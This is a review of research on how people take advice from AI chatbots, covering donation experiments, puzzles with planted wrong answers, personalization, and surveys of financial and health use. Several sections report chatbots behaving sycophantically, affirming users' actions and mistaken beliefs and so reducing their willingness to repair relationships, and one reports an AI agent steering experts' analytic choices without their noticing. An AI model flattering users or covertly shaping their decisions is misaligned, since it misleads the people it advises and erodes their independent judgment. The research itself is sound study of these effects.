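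The chatbot may still have had a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that talking to it could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with having no advisor. There is better evidence that the two kinds of advisor had similar effects. Maier and colleagues calculated that the donations were about five times as likely if the kind of advisor made no difference as if it did. When they compared the chatbot with no advisor, the donations were only 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot made no difference.

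The chatbot and the human probably had similar effects because they suggested similar amounts. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how it would divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it suggested about £60 less, almost exactly what another participant would suggest. The researchers conclude that it accommodated the user's point of view. Because the chatbot mostly approved of what people already planned, the similar donations don't show that they resisted its influence. The experiment would have tested whether people defer to the chatbot if it had recommended giving everything away.

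The ratings don't show that people saw the chatbot as an expert either. The human advisors were ordinary people recruited online, with no special knowledge of charities, and they wrote very little. People could prefer a well-informed chatbot to these advisors and still think less of it than of a professional. The trustworthiness scale also combined honesty, competence and loyalty, so it can't show whether people thought the chatbot knew more or had better intentions. Only 64% of the people with a human advisor believed that the advisor was human, but the main results were the same among those who did.

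### Following advice and being influenced by it

The high rates at which people say they follow personal advice from AI are difficult to interpret, because people can follow advice that doesn't change what they do. For example, someone who already plans to give £40 and hears that £40 sounds fair follows the advice by giving £40. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents chat with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though the researchers had told everyone to treat it with caution.

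But 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed its advice, and people can try a hiking route a chatbot mentions without considering the chatbot an authority. Participants also decided what counted as following advice. If the chatbot said to talk to a manager, someone who would have done so anyway could honestly report having followed the advice. Others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study had no human advisor, so it can't show whether people would have followed a career counselor's advice more often.

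People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which counts against the idea that they only followed advice they already agreed with. This is a correlation, though, and a much stronger predictor was whether people said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice.

If people accept advice mindlessly, they should accept it less often when more depends on it. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship between how consequential the advice was and how often people followed it. Even among participants who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. Participants reported following career advice less often than health advice, 65% compared with 73%. However, the researchers did not assign the stakes at random, and most participants raised fairly minor problems, so the study provides little evidence about decisions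 such as leaving a job.

The advice also had no measurable benefit. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. A user who feels better after taking a chatbot's advice may therefore wrongly credit the advice for the improvement and trust the chatbot more the next time.

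Researchers can measure influence more clearly with puzzles that have right answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o whenever they wished. Without telling them, the researchers made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

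In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, adopting the AI's judgment as one's own without examining it. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands a limited task to a tool such as a calculator but keeps thinking about the problem.

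The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often make the same mistakes without it. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the damage. The damage was greater among regular users in the second experiment. People who consulted the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit solved 20% of the puzzles on which it was wrong, while participants solved 47% when no chatbot was available.

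The chatbot changed many people's answers, but "surrender" is a questionable description of this. Shaw and Nave counted participants as surrendering if they followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if they rejected it and found the right one. By this rule, someone who trusts a calculator without knowing it is broken has surrendered to it. Participants also had good reason to expect the chatbot to be right, since puzzles like these are well known and nobody had warned them that it would be wrong about half the time.

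The third experiment gives some evidence of how people respond when they see a chatbot make errors. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither money nor feedback. This fits the idea that people rely on a chatbot because they believe it is accurate, and rely on it less when they see that it isn't. They still followed more than half of its wrong answers, but they had only six puzzles to learn how unreliable it was. Participants received the money and feedback together, so it is unclear which made them more careful.

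Time pressure had less effect. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit. This result doesn't support Reeves and Nass's expectation that busy people would stop treating machines as tools. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

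The three studies gave people different reasons to accept the chatbot's answer. A puzzle has a right answer, so someone who can't find it has a good reason to accept the chatbot's. People deciding what to do with their own £97 aren't missing a right answer in that way, and those with an advisor had already named an amount. A more generous donation could also cost a lottery winner a lot of money, while a wrong puzzle answer cost nothing when there was no bonus.

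Luettgau and colleagues studied decisions in people's own lives, which should matter more to them than a puzzle, but had to rely on what people said about those decisions. If Maier and colleagues had only asked people whether they followed the chatbot's advice, many would probably have said yes, because the chatbot had affirmed most of their plans. The high rate of reported compliance and the lack of a clear effect on donations are therefore compatible.

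### Advisors who agree

A chatbot that agrees with people can make them more certain of their plans, though it may not change those plans. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only cases where commenters had said yes. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

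Maier and colleagues object that people on Reddit are expected to be argumentative, which makes chatbots look agreeable by comparison. They avoided this problem in their own comparison and still found a large gap, 87% against 47%. However, their human advisors wrote so little that some may have expressed no opinion of the plan.

To measure the effects of sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. The conflicts included leaving someone out and interfering in someone else's business. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's behavior as justified and morally acceptable for half of the participants, and as unjustified and unacceptable for the others. Each conversation lasted eight rounds.

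People who talked to the agreeing chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the Stanford experiments, flattery made people feel better and like the computer more, while here agreement also affected how people intended to treat another person.

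Maier and colleagues found no clear effect of a live conversation, perhaps because their two kinds of advisor recommended similar things. The chatbots in this experiment took opposite sides, but none was neutral, so agreement may have made people more stubborn, criticism may have made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

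The researchers also tested whether the effect depends on the advisor seeming human, using written replies to imagined conflicts instead of live chats. In an experiment with 801 people, everyone read replies written by AI, but some believed that another person had written them. The label did not significantly change how much agreement affected people's judgments, as in several of the label-swap experiments on moral advice, though people rated the supposed human more highly, especially for integrity. In another experiment, with 804 people, a warm, informal tone did not change people's judgments either. If humanlike cues made people defer, that tone should have increased the effect of the chatbot's verdict.

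The ratings differ from those in the donation experiment, where people preferred the chatbot, which wrote eight times as much as the human and gave more reasons. Cheng and colleagues kept the text the same, so their result shows the effect of the label alone. People may start with a preference for human advice and still prefer a chatbot that writes more useful replies than the human they are actually talking to.

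Trusting an advisor more because it agrees seems to fit poorly with the script people follow with experts. A patient who suggests a diagnosis expects the doctor to reject it if it is wrong. Cheng and colleagues point out that people seek advice partly to have their biases challenged, and an advisor who always agrees can't challenge them. Someone who returns to a chatbot because it took their side in a quarrel seems to be treating it more like a loyal friend than an expert.

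But people also like experts who agree with them. Some patients change doctors until they hear what they want, and they want to hear it from a doctor because they give a doctor's agreement more weight. Participants sometimes described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment on labels, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the advisor objective. They may have treated it as an impartial judge who ruled in their favor. But they could also have called the advisor objective because they liked its answer, just as applicants in the mock job interviews thought the interviewer was more expert if they got the job.

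We would learn more from whether people accept a judgment they don't want. The critical chatbot told people they had behaved badly in conflicts they knew far more about than it did. If this made them less sure of themselves, they were taking its judgment seriously, which a wish for an ally couldn't explain. A comparison with people who had no conversation would show how much of the difference came from the criticism.

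### Repeated conversations and personalization

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined whether people come to see a chatbot as more of an expert as they get to know it, which a single chat can't show. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information.

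People rated all three versions as slightly more competent and useful with each session, and felt closer to them. They also became more receptive to the advice. Personalization made no detectable difference to the trends in competence, usefulness and closeness. Earlier research found that people came to like a "friend" chatbot less over three weeks. The difference in results may depend on what the chatbot is for, or five days may be too short for people to lose interest.

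Repeated use may not have caused these changes. Every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions five days in a row. The analysis also left out the participants who quit, about one in ten, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

After the five days, people were more comfortable asking an AI chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts on the subject. This may have been for reasons other than expertise, since a chatbot is free, always available and unlikely to gossip. People's views of what is acceptable shifted much more for seeking friendship or care from chatbots than for seeking advice, although they may already have approved of seeking advice. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which a chatbot that remembered its users seemed more like a friend and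 less like a tool. This supports Borges and Gill's view that memory can stop people from seeing an AI as a tool, but it isn't evidence that they see it as an expert instead.

The evidence on whether personalization makes people follow advice is inconsistent. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot personal information raised the share of people who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. In the five-day study, people were at first less receptive to advice from both personalized versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know about them in their first conversation. That can't fully explain the result, because the version with memory had nothing to remember in the first session. Another possible cause the researchers mention is that both personalized versions had extra instructions on how to tailor their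 replies.

After the last session, participants also chose among AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. They believed their bonus depended partly on how plausible their choices were. People who had used a personalized chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others. Those who had used the version with memory accepted somewhat more of the plausible ones. This fits the idea from Landes and colleagues that people check whether advice seems good enough before they accept it. Familiarity may make people more willing to accept reasonable suggestions but not absurd ones.

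### Taking credit for the chatbot's ability

People who accept a chatbot's answer may also come to feel that its ability is their own. In Croom's first experiment, 264 accounting students read financial reports from two companies and answered questions about them. Some typed questions to a chatbot called FinGPT and watched its replies appear word by word. Others saw the same questions and nearly identical replies as fixed text, and the rest had no AI help. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 11, how well they could answer such questions *without* assistance, and took a ten-question quiz on the reports.

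| | Interactive chatbot | Fixed AI text | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own unaided ability | 6.69 | 6.22 | 6.11 |
| Quiz score out of 10 | 6.05 | 6.65 | 4.62 |

Students who had chatted with FinGPT thought they were more capable than those who had read its replies as fixed text, but they scored lower on the quiz. Those who read the fixed text rated themselves about the same as students with no AI, so AI help alone didn't inflate their self-ratings. Croom argues that a conversation makes people feel in control of what the tool produces, which makes it harder to tell its ability from their own. The students who chatted did report more control over the replies, averaging 6.8 out of 11 compared with 4.8.

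The difference in self-ratings between the chat and the fixed text is small, and it was statistically significant only because Croom had predicted its direction. But a second experiment gave a similar result when everyone typed questions and only the chatbot's interactivity varied, so asking questions can't be the whole explanation. In a third experiment, interactivity raised people's opinion of their own ability only when the task was complex. People who rated their ability more highly were also more willing to invest.

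This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat a chatbot as an expert. People who consult an accountant don't usually conclude that they themselves are good at accounting. They are more likely to count a tool's abilities as their own, as drivers may overestimate how well they know a city after years of following a navigation system. Still, students can overestimate their own understanding after a clear lecture, even though they regard the lecturer as an expert. Croom's experiments had no human advisor, so they can't show that people take credit only for the abilities of tools.

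Shaw and Nave also found that access to a chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. But someone can be confident in an answer because they trust its source. Croom's question is more informative because it was about working without the chatbot.

People who think highly of themselves can still rely on the chatbot. Students who chatted with FinGPT wrote answers that resembled its text more closely than students who read the fixed version did. Someone preparing to negotiate a salary could likewise take most of their argument from a chatbot, feel that they had worked it out themselves, and overestimate how well they could defend it when the employer pushed back.

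## Surveys, choice studies and usage records

Participants in an experiment use whatever advisor the researchers give them, but in everyday life someone with a job offer can ask a chatbot, a career counselor, both or neither, and can ask for information without asking for an opinion. People's choice of advisor, and what they want from each kind, may show what role they give AI.

### Facts from an AI, a recommendation from a person

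Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026), in *Autonomy or Guidance*, studied this role most directly. They gave laypeople a health scenario and a finance scenario, and examined which of four advisor designs people preferred. The designs came from moral debates about whether an advisor should aim for the best outcome or protect a person's freedom to choose. Under "complete agency", the advisor only gives information. Under "guided agency", it also gives a recommendation. The other two designs, "outcome efficacy" and "outcome expectancy", prioritize the result.

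In both scenarios, people rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They preferred complete agency with an AI and guided agency with a human expert. In the job example, they would want both the counselor and the chatbot to compare the pay and the commute, but only the counselor to add "I'd take it".

People tend to think less of a human expert who explains the options but doesn't recommend one. In *Decisional autonomy undermines advisees' judgments of experts in medicine and in life*, Kassirer, Levine and Gaertig (2020) report six experiments with 3,867 people. In most, people imagined a hard choice, such as one between two medical procedures with different risks. The expert explained the options and then either recommended one or left the decision to the person. Kassirer and colleagues call the recommendation "paternalistic", but people were free to reject it, so it closely resembles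 guided agency.

The second experiment, with 451 people, compared three kinds of decision. These are the average ratings of the expert, from 1 to 7.

| Decision | Competence, no recommendation | Competence, with recommendation | Helpfulness, no recommendation | Helpfulness, with recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical procedure | 5.18 | 5.52 | 4.36 | 5.43 |
| Retirement plan | 4.82 | 5.38 | 3.87 | 5.04 |
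| Presentation at work | 5.78 | 5.76 | 4.54 | 5.35 |

People rated experts who made a recommendation as more helpful in every case. They also rated them as more competent overall, but not in the workplace case, and in the medical case alone the difference fell just short of significance. In later experiments, a recommendation improved the ratings even when patients hadn't asked for one, so they weren't just rewarding a doctor for answering the question. It also helped when the expert had already gone through similar cases with the person, so people weren't only responding to effort. Doctors don't seem to expect this. When the researchers asked 127 physicians which approach would make them seem more competent to a patient, 56% chose leaving the decision to the patient.

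In the last experiment, 805 people made a real choice between two raffles and could pay a supposed raffle expert up to 10 cents. On average, a recommendation made no difference to how they rated or paid the expert. Only people who found the choice difficult thought less of an expert who made no recommendation.

So people expect human experts to say what they would do, at least when a decision is hard. Wiesenfeld and Nov found that people don't want the same from a chatbot, which suggests that they don't simply apply their script for experts to AI. A general preference for independence can't explain the result, because the same study covered human experts.

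Wanting only the facts fits best with treating AI as an instrument, but it could have other causes. Some people may think an AI knows the options well but has poor judgment, which is a belief about its competence. Others may suspect the motives of the company that runs it. The two papers also measured different things, since Kassirer and colleagues mostly recorded what people thought of an expert whose advice they had read. People might say they want only facts from a chatbot and still find it evasive when it won't recommend an option. Researchers could check this by repeating the raffle experiment with an AI as the expert.

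An AI's design may also change what people expect from it. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but "just the facts" from AI* quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov on earlier research in which people were much more likely to follow advice from a human, such as a romantic partner, than from an AI. The difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human. A romantic partner is not usually an expert, so the difference may reflect closeness more than authority.

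*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people wanted "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does large parts of a task while a human keeps the right to approve the result or make the final decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people used an AI as an advisor, a coach or a delegate in negotiations among several parties. When asked which they would use again, 107 chose the advisor, 47 the delegate and 37 the coach, although the delegate had produced the largest overall gains.

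Those players seem to have wanted more than facts from an AI, and many who chose the advisor said it had performed well. They had seen it at work in a game with a measurable payoff, while Wiesenfeld and Nov's participants were imagining decisions about their health and money. People may become more willing to hear an AI's recommendation once they have evidence that its advice is good.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

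People consider more than competence when they choose an advisor. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* describes three experiments by Eric So of MIT and Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang of the University of Chicago. When the researchers presented a human and an AI as about equally competent, most people preferred the human and would pay more for the human's services.

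In one of the experiments, 965 people imagined a problem such as a large credit card debt. Some imagined that the debt came from unavoidable medical bills, and others that it came from frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain the problem to a human unless the cause was embarrassing. Another experiment, with 744 people, varied how embarrassing the problem was and how competent the human and AI advisors were. People chose the AI if the problem was embarrassing enough, such as being caught overstating their qualifications, or if the AI seemed skilled enough.

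The effect of skill is consistent with people choosing the source they think is more accurate, but that alone does not explain why they preferred a human described as equally competent. They may have valued human contact, or they may not have fully believed the description, since people in these studies generally rated human advisors as more competent.

The effect of embarrassment fits poorly with the view that media equal real life, because someone who responded to an AI exactly as to a person would be just as ashamed to tell it about the frivolous spending. In the third experiment, people described an embarrassing financial or technical problem of their own and earned more for disclosing more. They justified their behavior 33% of the time to a human and 15% of the time to an AI. The 15% could be a weak social response to the AI, since a person entering a debt into a calculator would not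 make excuses for it. But participants could also have been justifying themselves to the researchers, who would read what they wrote.

Embarrassed people were also more likely to prefer the AI even when they thought the human was more competent. People may therefore consult an AI without considering it the better expert, and statistics on how many people consult one do not necessarily show how many see it that way.

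People's preference for human or AI advice also depends on the subject. In the first study of *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice). The average was 63. Only technology and software fell on the AI side, at 46, and people most wanted human advice about dating and relationships. These ratings don't show whether people preferred humans for their competence or for other benefits of talking to a person. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which 841 people compared human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits. People had no strong default dislike of algorithms, and how they weighed control against benefits depended on whether the decision was financial or romantic.

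When people evaluate the advice itself, they sometimes rate AI below experts. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), expert advice scored higher than AI advice on nine of ten measures. People rated expert advice 0.47 standard deviations easier to read and 0.39 better suited to the person's situation. They rated AI advice 0.19 standard deviations more knowledgeable than advice from online communities, but trusted the two about equally. Since the advice differed in how it was written, the gap between expert and AI advice may reflect the writing as much as the source.

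A chatbot can also fail to act like an expert. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross on people with mistaken beliefs about money. An ordinary chatbot changed those beliefs about as much as a text box that asked people to reflect on why they held them. A chatbot the researchers designed to challenge the beliefs had a larger and lasting effect. According to So, the ordinary chatbot's effect was weak partly because it tends to agree with users. When it agrees with a mistaken belief, users have no correction to defer to.

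### Machines, tools and companions

If the role people give AI determines how much they rely on it, then introducing it in a different role should change how much they rely on it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos about language models, or none. The *machine* video explained how a model predicts the next word. The *tool* video covered uses such as summarizing text, and the *companion* video suggested that a model could be a social partner able to connect with people.

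Everyone then rated how much language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The highest possible rating was 7.

| Type of capacity | Companion video | Other groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The emotional ratings were still very low, so few viewers can have believed that a chatbot has a rich inner life. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on either set of ratings.

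On a seven-point scale, people's trust in what language models produce averaged 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other groups in between. So people who saw more of a mind in AI did not trust its output more. This fits Sundar's idea that being a machine can be an advantage for an advisor, but the tool video also showed people useful things a model can do, which is itself a reason to trust one.

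Nine months later, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment with 604 people to measure reliance. After the videos, participants answered eight hard factual questions, with prewritten replies from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that diving there was banned.

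The companion video again raised people's opinion of AI's mental capacities, but none of the videos changed how often people's answers agreed with Theta's overall. The machine video made people rely less on replies that contradicted themselves, so learning how a model works may have made them more alert to an obvious warning sign. Among people who watched the companion video, those who rated language models' cognitive abilities after using Theta gave lower ratings (5.41) than those who rated them before (5.83). This suggests that experience can weaken the impression a video leaves, though Theta was deliberately made unreliable.

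The experiment gives little support to the idea that seeing AI as more of a social partner makes people defer to it more. But it tested factual questions, where it should matter little whether people see the source as a companion. Users could still defer more to a chatbot that seems to understand people when they ask, for example, whether a new boss sounds difficult to work for.

### How many people ask AI for advice

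Estimates of how many people consult AI about money vary widely. PLANADVISER's *While Clients May Be Using AI, They Still Want Human Support* reports on a 2026 survey by the financial guidance company Addition Wealth, in which 74% of respondents used AI in everyday life but only 21% used it for their finances. According to Credit One Bank's *51% of US Consumers Expect AI to Replace Financial Advisors* (2026), 26% of US consumers had sought financial advice from an AI app or chatbot in the past year. Zaino cites a 2026 report by the bank TD in which more than half of respondents used AI to help manage their finances, up from 10% a year earlier. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) cites a figure of 51% for using AI to get financial "advice or information".

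Differences in the survey questions probably account for much of this variation. Someone who asks a chatbot what an index fund is has used it for financial information, and someone who has it sort their spending into categories has used it to manage their finances, but neither has asked for its judgment. In Credit One Bank's survey, which came closer to measuring deference, 20% of consumers said they had made a significant financial decision based primarily on an AI tool's recommendation. But they were judging their own motives, and a recommendation that agrees with an existing plan can easily seem decisive.

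People also report considerable caution. Only 14% of Addition Wealth's respondents fully trusted AI, though many human financial advisors might not earn full trust either. American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports that 55% of consumers in TD's survey would rather wait longer for a recommendation than rely on one from an AI agent alone, while 30% would take the faster AI recommendation even if it meant less human contact.

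The Employee Benefit Research Institute's *Nearly Half of Consumers Trust AI* (2026) found that nearly half of privately insured American adults say they trust AI health tools at least as much as their health care provider, though providers were still the most trusted source. EMARKETER's *Consumers value AI for health info, but prefer human guidance* breaks down people's preferences by the kind of help they need.

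| Kind of help | Prefer humans only | Prefer humans and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness guidance | 39% | 44% |
| Explaining medical test results | 46% | 41% |
| Medication safety information | 47% | 40% |
| Managing mental health | 53% | 34% |

EMARKETER attributes the pattern to rising stakes. That is plausible for test results and medication, where a mistake can be dangerous, but mental health also differs from general wellness in how much people want to feel understood. The last row is surprising given So's experiments, since many people find mental health problems embarrassing and might be expected to prefer an AI. Perhaps their wish for a person who cares outweighs their fear of being judged.

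In a West Health and Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults in late 2025, 14% of recent users of AI for health information said they had skipped a visit to a provider because of its advice, according to the website Likelier. These users let an AI's answer replace a professional's, at least for that problem. But a visit also takes time and money, so they may have settled for an answer they considered inferior. The survey also suggests that many people use AI to prepare for a consultation, since 46% felt more confident asking providers questions after using it.

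### What people ask for in conversation

Conversation records don't rely on people's memory of what they did. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* classified chatbot conversations by how much control the user kept, from the AI working alone to the human doing everything. In 72% of them, the human led and the AI assisted. In 18%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input, and these conversations were concentrated in tasks that produce documents. Users doing the same kind of task still differed in how much control they kept.

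The scale measures who directs the work, not how much weight the user gives to the answer, so people who lead most of their conversations may still rely on the chatbot's guidance as a client would. A patient can ask a doctor every question on a list and still do exactly what the doctor recommends. Likewise, someone who asks a chatbot to compare two job offers and then takes the one it recommends could count as leading.

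Separating requests for facts from requests for judgments would help, and Anthropic's analysis of personal guidance does this better than the surveys. However, people don't always get the kind of answer they ask for. MIT Sloan describes research by Choukhmane on questions about money, in which only 6% of people mentioned liquidity (how easily they could get at their cash), but 83% of the AI's responses did. Saving appeared in 20% of the questions and 76% of the answers. Like a good advisor, and unlike an instrument, the AI raised things people had not asked about, so a user who came for information may leave with advice.

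People can also take that advice to a human professional, which may change what the professional recommends. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor who can predict what a client's AI will recommend but not whether the client will consult it. In the model, the advisor counteracts the AI's recommendation. Suppose a career counselor thinks the applicant should ask for $65,000, expects the chatbot to suggest $75,000, and expects the applicant to average the two recommendations. The counselor can bring the applicant to $65,000 by recommending $55,000. But if the applicant never consults the chatbot, they will ask for $10,000 less than the counselor thinks they should.

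This is a mathematical result about an advisor who cares only about the final decision, so it does not show how real counselors react. But it suggests that AI could influence people who never use it, because counselors may adjust their advice for clients they wrongly assume have asked a chatbot.

### What people can report about their own deference

Wiesenfeld and Nov acknowledge that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they choose. In the passage quoted in the blog post, they note that many people still use AI systems that make decisions for them, despite the strong preference for autonomy in their study. The preference and the behavior may be partly consistent, because a person can let an AI book a table and still want to make their own decisions about surgery. But people can also be wrong about how much an AI has influenced them.

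In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Each specialist analyzed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favored. The agent made the best honest case for that option, and the specialists did not know it had been chosen at random.

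The specialists took the agent's side on 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip also set the agent's preference on the final recommendation, but the effect was much smaller, about 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. Afterwards, more than half of the specialists considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

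The specialists may have found the arguments convincing and adopted them as their own, so they had little reason to mention where they came from. Or they may have gone along because both options were defensible and disagreeing took effort. Either way, a survey question about trust in AI would not have revealed how much the agent had shaped their work. A survey could also overstate an AI's influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, people thought more highly of the chatbot than of a human advisor but donated no differently.

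CASA predicts that people will deny their social responses to computers, as the Stanford students denied having been polite to one. Similarly, someone who says they want only facts from an AI might still treat its recommendation as an expert's after receiving it. Defenders of CASA can therefore discount Wiesenfeld and Nov's result, but they would also have to discount self-reports that favor CASA, such as the finding that nearly half of insured adults trust AI as much as their health care provider.
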